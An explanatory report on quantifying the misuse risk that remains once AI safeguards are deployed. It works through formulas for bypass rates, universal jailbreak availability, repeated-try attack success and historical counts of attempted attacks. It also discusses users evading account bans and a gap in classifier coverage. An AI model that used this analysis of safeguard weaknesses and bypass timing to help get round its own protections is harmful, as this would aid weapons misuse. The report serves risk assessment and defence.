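# Estimating the misuse risk that remains after AI safeguards are deployed

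## What residual misuse risk is

Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from deliberate misuse of an AI model that remains once the model's safeguards are working as deployed. Expected harm weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten deaths. Developers need to estimate this risk when a model has dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computers, and they have added safeguards to keep that knowledge from people who would use it to do harm. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

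OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company assesses residual risk and decides whether to release a model. Staff compile a Safeguards Report for each release that needs one. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and an assessment of the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the report along with tests of the model's abilities and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that leaves open how much may remain.

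### Safeguards, bypasses and uplift

A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or stops misuse of a deployed model. Developers usually combine several. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. Refusal training taught the model to decline requests for help with biological weapons. Classifier guards, which are separate models, read inputs and outputs in real time and blocked dangerous content. A fast one picked out anything related to biology, and a slower one judged whether the user should see the answer. OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of abuse and banned offenders' accounts.

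A bypass is any event where a user gets help that the safeguards should have withheld. It may be a single answer that the safeguards fail to block, or it may come from abuse of an exemption, the permission some vetted customers have to use a model without some of its safeguards. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, one bypass method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous domain. Anthropic explained why in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a method that works once would be of limited use.

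How much a bypass matters depends on uplift, which is how much access to the model increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. Developers measure uplift on a helpful-only model, a version with the safeguards removed, because refusals would hide it in a test. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had a helpful-only Claude, and biodefense experts graded the plans. Such a trial approximates the uplift an attacker could get if the safeguards failed completely. However, it tests only written plans, and OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound because users keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

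Uplift is measured relative to a baseline. Baseline risk is the expected harm if the model did not exist, and developers choose different dates for this comparison. OpenAI defines its threshold for dangerous biological capability by help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 report counted harm beyond what 2023 tools allowed. A baseline that includes every rival model now on sale gives a smaller figure, called the marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards.

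### The basic formula

The simplest estimate uses five quantities. N is the number of attempts a year, where an attempt is a sustained effort by a person or group to cause large-scale harm. D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with full use of it, and b is the chance that an attacker bypasses the safeguards.

An attacker who gets past the safeguards succeeds with probability p₁. One who does not is back at p₀. Averaging over the two cases and multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage gives

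yearly expected harm = N × D × [b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀]

The baseline is N × D × p₀. Subtracting it leaves the part due to the model:

N × D × b × (p₁ − p₀)

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, attackers make ten attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with full use of it, and 20% of attackers bypass the safeguards.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | About one success every |
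|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline) | 10 × 0.1% = 0.010 | 100 years |
| Model without safeguards | 10 × 0.5% = 0.050 | 20 years |
| Model with safeguards | 10 × (20% × 0.5% + 80% × 0.1%) = 0.018 | 56 years |

Without safeguards the model adds 0.040 successes a year, and with them it adds 0.008. The safeguards therefore remove four fifths of the added risk, but the total falls by less than two thirds because they don't affect attackers who would succeed without the model. A developer could describe the remaining risk as 0.018, the total, or as 0.008, the increase over the baseline, so readers have to check which one a published figure refers to. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the increase over the baseline. If a success killed 10,000 people on average, that increase would come to 80 expected deaths a year. Whether 80 is acceptable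 depends on risk tolerance, the level of expected harm that a decision-maker is willing to accept.

Tests on helpful-only models help estimate p₁. Red teams, which developers pay to try to defeat their safeguards, provide evidence about b. Little can be measured about the number of attempts, the damage or the chance of success without AI, and Clymer and colleagues leave these estimates to specialists in the threat. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates, is one way to get these numbers.

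The formula also shows which term each measure changes. Refusals and classifier guards lower b. Monitoring that catches a user halfway through a project lowers the chance of success for someone who has already got past those safeguards. Measures outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure, lower the damage or the chance of success whether or not the attacker used AI.

### What the formula hides

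The formula treats N as fixed, though a model can change how many people try. Some people may try only because help seems close at hand, while the prospect of being banned or reported to the police may deter others. Suppose that in the invented case the guarded model leads to five more attempts a year. Expected successes rise from 0.018 to 0.027. The baseline stays at 0.010, since those five people would have done nothing without the model, so the part due to the model more than doubles, from 0.008 to 0.017, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Clymer and colleagues also hold the number of attempts constant in their more detailed model. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

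The value of b also varies with effort and over time. An attacker who keeps trying for months is more likely to get past the safeguards than one who gives up after an evening, so Clymer and colleagues replace b with a curve relating the time a person spends evading safeguards to the number of dangerous requests they get answered. The odds also change from week to week as new bypasses circulate and developers fix the vulnerabilities. A bypass can also be partial. Anthropic found that many successful jailbreaks yielded less detail than a helpful-only model would give. If the attackers who get through in the invented case have only a 0.3% chance of success, the model adds 0.004 successes a year, half the earlier figure.

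The factors depend on one another, and this is the hardest problem to see. Multiplying averages is safe only if the people who bypass safeguards are otherwise typical attackers, and there is little reason to think they are. Suppose two of the ten invented attempts are by skilled people and eight are by unskilled people. The skilled people always bypass the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.3% to 1.7%. The unskilled people never do, though full use of the model would have raised their chance from 0.05% to 0.2%. The averages are the same as before: 20% bypass, 0.1% success without the model and 0.5% with it. But expected successes with safeguards are now 0.038 a year instead of 0.018, and the part due to the model is 0.028, three and a half times the first answer of 0.008.

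An estimate built on averages can also be too high. Skilled attackers may gain little from the model because they already know most of what it could tell them. If the model lifts the skilled pair only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and the eight others keep the averages the same, the part due to the model drops to 0.004. Since the estimate can be badly wrong in either direction, it helps to know who gets through as well as how many.

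In 2025, Anthropic doubted that anyone could confidently fill in such a formula for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because there are no solid real-world statistics on attacks that rely on AI. It instead set itself a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. A qualitative argument still implies a judgment about each factor. For example, calling an obstacle significant implies that b is small for the attackers who matter.

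### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

For several years developers hardly needed to estimate b. They ran capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. If a model gave an attacker no real help even without safeguards, p₁ was about equal to p₀, so the risk due to the model was close to zero however easily people got around its refusals. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) turned this reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The template distinguished this version, which researchers call an inability argument, from control arguments, which hold that a system cannot cause a given harm with its existing safeguards in place.

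The inability argument weakened in 2025. In April OpenAI wrote in its framework that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, but that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections before it had determined whether the model required them. It later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and it then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The commentary site AI Lab Watch wrote in its post *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI's safeguards for that model were the company's first to be "load-bearing".

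These were precautions, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. But both companies no longer had evidence that their models could not help, so the case for release rested on the safeguards. OpenAI made a firmer finding in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

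Clymer and colleagues start from this newer position, assuming that tests have already shown the model without safeguards to be of real use to an attacker. This rules out an inability argument, so the developer must instead show that the model with safeguards poses about as much risk as a less capable model without them. Such a claim goes out of date faster than one about capability, because more people try to get around the safeguards after release and they share what they find. The developer therefore has to keep testing for as long as the model is available.

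The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had by then proposed a general method for judging safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which keep a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.
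3. It gathers evidence that they work, for instance from red teams and automated tests, and brings in outside parties to collect the evidence or to assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made at the start, and ideally shows that reasoning to outsiders for criticism.

The method excludes theft of the model, and its steps don't define what result would be good enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's companion post to the paper by Clymer and colleagues, discusses which measurements of a safeguard should count and what threshold on them corresponds to a given level of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers increasingly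 rely on safeguards but have no agreed way to judge whether they are effective or to compare them between models.

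## Units of risk: per query, per attacker, per release and per year

Developers and researchers report safeguard failures in different units, which makes the figures hard to compare. For example, if safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who sends 100 of them will probably get at least one answer. But if the attacker needs 30 answers to succeed, the same safeguards look stronger, because getting that many would take about 3,000 requests on average.

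Most published figures use one of four units. The per-query rate is the chance that a single dangerous request gets an answer the safeguards should have blocked. It is the easiest to measure, and it suits engineering decisions, such as which of two versions of a classifier guard to run. The per-attacker rate is the chance that one person or group gets the help it needs over a whole project, which is b in the basic formula. It suits judging whether safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so one attempt can include many queries.

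Per-release risk is the risk from one model while it is available. Developers use it because they approve models one at a time. Yearly risk adds up the risk from all attackers over twelve months. It is the unit for comparing AI misuse with other hazards or with a stated tolerance.

### From one query to one attacker

Converting a per-query rate into a per-attacker rate requires knowing how many answers the attacker needs. If one is enough, the calculation starts with the chance that every try fails. With a 1% bypass chance per query, a single try fails 99% of the time, and 100 independent tries all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 63%. In general, for K tries with chance p each,

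chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how much a reported success rate depends on the number of tries. The paper also measures the effect on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests. Its success rate is the share of requests for which at least one response passed. The rate was 0% with one try per request. With 100 tries per request, it rose to 50%, according to a grading model that scored the content of the answers.

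If all 50 requests were equally hard, a 50% attack success rate over 100 tries would mean a 0.7% chance of success per try. A test with one try at each request would then find no successful attacks about 70% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. Grading errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as dangerous, a model that had never failed would appear to have a 63% attack success rate over 100 tries.

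Suppose an attacker needs answers to 30 questions, and each query has a 90% chance of getting through. With one try per question, the chance of getting all 30 answers is 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so a safeguard that fails on 90% of queries would still stop 96% of such attackers. With two tries per question the chance rises to 74%, and with three to 97%. Account bans limit the number of tries, so they can matter a great deal even when they leave the per-query bypass rate unchanged.

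*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the role of chance in jailbreak tests, calls these two ways of counting OR-aggregation (at least one try succeeds) and AND-aggregation (all of them do). The paper applies both to repeated tries at the same query, but the choice also arises for a whole project. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers, which puts biological weapons closer to the AND case. However, the company acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is difficult to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

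Anthropic has also used a unit based on time. It earlier estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. At 10%, an attacker working for 60 days would almost certainly have the jailbreak on at least one day, but on only about six days in total. Whether that counts as bypassing the safeguards depends on how much of the project needs the model's help.

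### When tries are not independent

Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that tries are independent. Neither assumption is realistic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats the success probability as an unknown quantity with its own distribution.

This variation makes the "at least one" figure too high. Suppose one question in ten has a 10% chance of success per try and the other nine have none. The average is still 1% per query, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries at a randomly chosen question is only about 10%, rather than 63%, because repeated tries at the other nine never succeed.

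For an attacker who needs every answer, multiplying per-query success rates together can instead understate the risk. Suppose nine attackers in ten have a universal jailbreak that works on every question, and the tenth has none. The average success rate per query is still 90%, but 90% of attackers now get all 30 answers, not the 4% that multiplying gives. The calculation makes the safeguards look more than twenty times better than they are, in the situation that worries developers most.

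Attackers can also learn from refusals and improve their chances on later tries, so an estimate of per-attacker risk based on the first few tries will be too low. If a ban or police intervention ends the attempts early, the estimate will be too high.

### From one year to ten

In the invented case from the previous section, the model with safeguards added an expected 0.008 successful attacks a year. An expected number this small is almost equal to the chance of at least one success, so the yearly chance is about 0.8%. The chance of ten years without a success is 0.992¹⁰, or 92.3%, which leaves a 7.7% chance of at least one. Adding the yearly figures gives 8%, which is close enough over a decade, but over a century addition gives 80% when the correct answer is 55%.

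Years aren't independent either. The 0.8% may itself be an average, for example of a one-in-ten chance that the true yearly risk is 8% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is zero. The ten-year figure then falls to 5.7%, because bad years occur only in the 8% case, where a decade is more likely to contain several. A trend has a much larger effect. If the yearly chance starts at 0.8% and rises by 0.8 percentage points each year, the ten-year figure is 36%. Models and safeguards change within months, so it is safer to treat a yearly estimate as the current rate than as a forecast for the decade.

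### The problem with counting by release

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from aviation of a limit per unit. The US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or 114,155 aircraft years. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, that limit would allow one such failure about every eleven years. The limit works because regulators can count flight hours. Releases are much harder to count, since models overlap and one attacker can use several.

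In February 2026 Anthropic had four models under its stricter protections: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Suppose an attacker in the invented case can try four models, each with a 20% chance of a bypass and each giving the same help. If the four share a weakness, so that anyone who can bypass one can bypass them all, the added risk stays at 0.008 successes a year. If the chances are independent, 59% of attackers can bypass at least one model, and the added risk is 0.024. Adding up four separate estimates gives 0.032, which is right only if no attacker can bypass more than one model. An estimate for any one model would be 0.008 in all three cases.

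Some evidence suggests that misuse is spread over several models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos classes. These are notable cases that Anthropic caught, so they can't show what share of all misuse each model attracts.

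Risks can also add up under a limit per release. Suppose a rule allows each release to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If six companies each keep five models available, the rule permits about 3% a year. A limit on the increase over the previous model has a similar flaw, because ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

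OpenAI's Safeguards Report supports a decision about one release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now also assesses its models together, in a Risk Report published every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it analyses a single model if that model is significantly more capable than those already assessed. In the first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", in both marginal and absolute terms.

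A company-wide assessment can cover failures that aren't specific to one model, but only if staff know where to look. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its blocking classifiers hadn't run on the platforms its contractors used to give feedback on models. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had overlooked it in its February report. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

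The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the core threats. Anthropic's absolute figure describes the risk from a hypothetical industry in which every company resembles Anthropic, so weak safeguards at an actual competitor don't raise it.

### Expected harm and the chance of a disaster

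Even two yearly figures may measure different things. Expected harm is an average over all outcomes. An exceedance probability is the chance that harm in a given period passes a stated level, such as 1,000 deaths in a year. Two hypothetical risks show the difference:

| | Small attacks | Rare large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One a year | One in 1,000 years |
| Deaths per attack | 10 | 10,000 |
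| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A decision-maker who cares only about average deaths should treat the two alike, but there are reasons to worry more about the rare attack. Ten thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals in a way that ten a year would not, and small attacks give authorities a chance to learn and respond. Anthropic makes a similar argument for giving biological weapons priority over chemical ones. It believes chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect them first.

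An exceedance probability also omits information about severity. If the threshold is 1,000 deaths in a year, a year in which attacks kill 900 people doesn't count, and a year with 2,000 deaths counts the same as one with 2 million. A fuller estimate gives the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds, along with the average number of deaths per year.

Murray and colleagues aim for claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, then run Monte Carlo simulations, which combine thousands of random draws from those ranges into a distribution for the total. They also give an example of a claim about average damage, that one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. If the only risk were a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, expected damage would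 be $10 billion a year. Someone sure of those numbers would be sure that expected damage exceeds $1 billion, even though the chance of damage exceeding $1 billion in a given year would be only 0.1%.

### Units in published estimates

| Kind of estimate | Unit | What is missing for a yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team and benchmark success rates | Per query, or per question over a set number of tries | Answers needed, tries available, number of attackers, damage |
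| Availability of universal jailbreaks | Share of days | Length of a project, number of attackers, damage |
| Uplift trials | Per attacker, as a change in score or success | Chance of a bypass, number of attempts, damage |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Reports | Per release, with the verdict in words | A number, and the overlap with other models |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | All the company's public models together, with the verdict in words | A number and a period |
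| Safety case of Clymer and colleagues | Expected harm per year from one assistant | Harm through other models |
| Estimates for biological attacks that Murray and colleagues describe | Change in the probability of an event, such as an epidemic started by a lone attacker | Damage per event, and the period if unstated |
| Cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues | Dollars of damage per year, as an average or an exceedance probability | Attack scenarios outside the model |

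## How many people attempt an attack

For biological and chemical weapons, the yearly number of attempts, N in the basic formula, is one of the least certain inputs to a risk estimate. Attempts are rare and secret, and testing a model cannot show how many people want to use it for mass murder. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than that in other factors, though governments with private information may have more ways to reduce it.

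### Historical records of attempts

The broadest source is the Global Terrorism Database, compiled from public material by START, a research consortium led by the University of Maryland. According to *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, it holds more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020, each of which must have at least one high-quality source. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* searched the database for the years to 2018 and found 347 chemical attacks and 31 biological ones, excluding ambiguous events and acts by states.

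START also keeps a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events that includes plots as well as attacks. An event must be deliberate, involve violence or the threat of it, and be the work of people acting independently of a state. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Crimes with no ideological motive go into a separate, newer database, so this one omits four of the five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012.

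A third set of counts, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, covers only biological incidents and includes many hoaxes and threats.

| Record | Period | What it counts | All events | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2018 | Clear cases of terrorism | 390 | 31 |
| START, attacks only | 1990–2024 | Ideological attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 28 |
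| START, all events | 1990–2024 | The same, plus abandoned and foiled plots | 593 | about 132 |
| START, criminal events | Mainly 2014–2023 | Attacks and plots without an ideology | 71 | 29 |
| Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | Attacks, hoaxes and threats | – | 42 |
| Biocrimes | 1990–2015 | Crimes using biological agents | – | 24 |

The yearly rate of ideological biological events ranges from 0.6 to almost 4, depending on the rule for what counts. Few of them resemble the catastrophes that developers worry about. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone, with five deaths. Every biological attack START has recorded since 2011 used a toxin, a poison from a living organism that cannot spread from person to person.

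The events also come in clusters. Binder traces the main peaks in attacks to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The general trend has been downward since about 2000. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* likewise finds that chemical incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020–2021. A long-run average is therefore a poor guide to any particular year, because the number of attacks depends so much on whether one organisation has taken up these weapons.

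Public sources miss many attempts, including plots that police foil quietly or that people give up. Other plots come to light years later, which may account for part of the recent decline. Righetti illustrates the undercount with ricin, a plant toxin. The United States has had about eight public incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it, a rate more than 30 times as high. The records are also an unreliable guide to where attempts occur. The United States accounts for 35% of the individuals START has identified, and Binder thinks the most likely reason is the openness of American courts.

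### What a clean record can show

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, so for that kind of attack the record of successes is empty. Suppose it has been empty for 50 years. If the yearly chance of a success is p, the chance of 50 clean years is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so a higher yearly chance would make such a long clean run surprising. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

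95% upper bound on the yearly chance ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without an event

For 50 years without an attack, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 6% on the yearly chance of one. A developer could hardly base a release decision on that, since a 6% yearly chance would mean an attack about every 17 years. The record also can't distinguish well between much smaller risks, because 50 years without an attack would occur 95% of the time if the yearly chance were 0.1% and 61% of the time if it were 1%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without an attack, and the yearly chance would have to stay constant throughout.

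Counting attacks instead of years doesn't help much. None of the 28 biological attacks in START's data started an epidemic, which gives an upper bound of 11% per attack, but some of those attacks used toxins, which can't start an epidemic.

A handful of past cases gives only a little more information about the rate of attempts than none would. Righetti counts about two recorded cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have pursued an epidemic weapon if it had been feasible. By the standard formula for rare events, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one case every 120 years to one every four.

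He therefore compares the rates of several kinds of violence, in attempts per million people per year. The two cases imply about 0.01. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents come to about 0.1. In a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters, answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, though he suspects some respondents misread the question. His own estimates are 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for other science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. For each of the first two groups, he considers anything from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate plausible.

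### Why cyberattacks are easier to count

Attackers try to break into computers constantly, so researchers can start from observed frequencies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates its baseline from aggregate statistics or from case studies that it generalises to other attackers and targets. A specialist reviews each model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the gap between cyber and biological risk estimation a difference of kind. Breach reports and vulnerability databases can correct a wrong estimate for cyberattacks, but an estimate for sophisticated biological attacks concerns what a hypothetical attacker would achieve, and there are almost no cases to check it against.

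Records of cyberattacks still have gaps, because a victim may never notice a breach, or may pay an extortionist and keep quiet. What counts as one attack is also unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That could count as one attack or about 200, so a loss estimate must use the same unit for the number of attacks and the damage per attack.

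Cyber baselines also go out of date quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* relies on statistics that are often two or three years old. Their age is an advantage for a baseline without AI, because attackers had not yet adopted AI widely, but the figures don't show how many attacks to expect now.

### Most people give up

Asking a chatbot a question out of curiosity does not count as an attempt, and most people who begin a serious project soon drop it. Righetti used past terrorist plots and the expert survey to estimate how long would-be attackers persist, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Among people who put in at least a month, he estimates that the share still going halves each time the duration doubles. About 32% last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The survey's median estimates were lower, at 5%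 for a year and 1% for two years.

The few who persist matter most because their chance of success is much higher. For science graduates trying to make a virus without AI help, the survey's median estimate of the chance of success in the laboratory was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that people who put in at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes, and those who put in at least six months for 85%. The number of people who ask dangerous questions is therefore a poor measure of risk, because ten times as many idle enquiries might add almost no risk. Clymer and colleagues account for this by using a distribution of how much effort attackers will put in.

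Skill is just as unevenly distributed. If Righetti's rates applied to everyone in his three groups who could afford the equipment, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year to make an epidemic weapon. People with biology doctorates would make fewer than 2% of those attempts, but they would account for about 70% of the yearly chance that someone able to produce and release a virus tries to do so. A small error in the number of skilled attackers can therefore matter more than a large error in the total number of attackers.

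The total also depends on how long an effort must last to count as an attempt. Righetti uses a threshold of one month, while Clymer and colleagues use two weeks. If the 1/t pattern holds for shorter efforts, the two-week threshold would give twice as many attempts from the same population.

### Does AI change the number of attempts?

*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a common reason to expect more attacks, which it takes from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Few people, if any, both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skills to those who want to use one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) claimed that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. On that view, if AI gave the skills to a hundred times as many people, the risk would be a hundred times as high. The claim holds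 only if people who gain the skills are as likely to want an attack as those who already had them.

Both arguments are mainly about success, since someone who would have tried and failed might now succeed. For N to rise, better odds must also persuade more people to start. Righetti finds this plausible because a person who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than one who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. In his scenario with strong AI help, he doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates and the general population, based on judgment rather than measurement, but leaves it unchanged for people with biology doctorates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges a rise in attempts "likely or probable" where AI helps attackers plan, with moderate confidence. It rates a rise only a "realistic possibility" where AI helps them coordinate,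 with low confidence.

Sceptics reply that motive and organisation limit the number of attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and an infectious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that don't spread from person to person, and the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. Formal groups were behind 64% of START's events and individuals behind 14%, which fits the idea that organisation matters.

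The doctorate figures show that ability alone rarely leads to an attack. They are weaker evidence about what happens when someone who already wants to kill gains the ability, the case that worries Karnofsky. Lone attackers may also have fewer allies to protect. Righetti's interviewees named Aum Shinrikyo and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski as attackers who might have pursued viruses if they had had access to modern biology.

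START knows of 32 plots that attackers abandoned, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. This suggests that many attackers choose whatever method looks practical, so some could turn to biological weapons if these became easier to use. It also suggests that attackers will still prefer bombs and guns as long as those are much easier to use.

Some also expect monitoring to deter people, but this is hard to test because there is usually no record of someone deciding not to try. Bans don't always work, as Anthropic's report shows. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A business with paying customers has more reason to return than a lone person who fears the police, so the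 case is weak evidence of how well monitoring deters individuals.

Historical data won't settle the dispute soon. If biological incidents normally occur once a year and AI doubled that rate, we would have only about an even chance of detecting a statistically significant rise after five years.

### What developers see in their own traffic

AI companies can observe some attempts before they become public. Anthropic's report describes five biological cases, including work to alter dangerous viruses and to design toxins. The people involved were working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The Washington Examiner's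 *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described the cases as scientists using the models to develop biological weapons, which goes beyond what Anthropic claimed.

These cases can't be used to estimate N, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and its 30-day search covered only one kind of user. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and a banned user can return under several names.

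Detection tends to catch careless users more often than careful ones. Anthropic regards open talk of harm as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because skilled users can make their requests look like legitimate research. Some also reach the models through services that don't retain what they type. Suppose 90 careless users and ten careful ones are misusing a model, and the developer catches half of the careless users but only one of the careful ones. Careful users are then 10% of the total but about 2% of those caught. A developer could correct for this if it knew what share of each group it detects, but estimating that share requires some knowledge of the people it missed.

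## How often safeguards fail while a model is deployed

A red team's success rate measures how well safeguards work at the time of the test. After release, users keep looking for bypasses and the developer keeps fixing them, so the model alternates between periods when its safeguards hold and periods when somebody has a working bypass. An attacker's chance of getting help (b in the basic formula) therefore depends on how often new bypasses appear and how long each one lasts.

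The discovery rate is the number of new working bypasses that people find in a given period, such as a year. Once someone has found a bypass, the time to notice is how long the developer takes to learn of it, and the time to fix is how long the developer then takes to stop it working. The bypass stays open for the sum of the two. If the safeguards then hold for a while before the next discovery,

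share of days with a working bypass = days open ÷ (days open + days between failures)

This share is the availability of a bypass. Reliability engineers calculate the share of time a machine is out of service in the same way.

### Availability and the chance of an opening

Suppose safeguards hold for 60 days on average before someone publishes a new universal jailbreak. The developer notices at once and takes 10 days to fix it. A bypass is then available on 10 of every 70 days, so an attacker who needs help on a particular day has about a 14% chance of getting it.

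An attacker who can wait has much better odds. If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, averaging one every 60 days, the chance of none in t days is e^(−t/60). Over 180 days that is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one opening.

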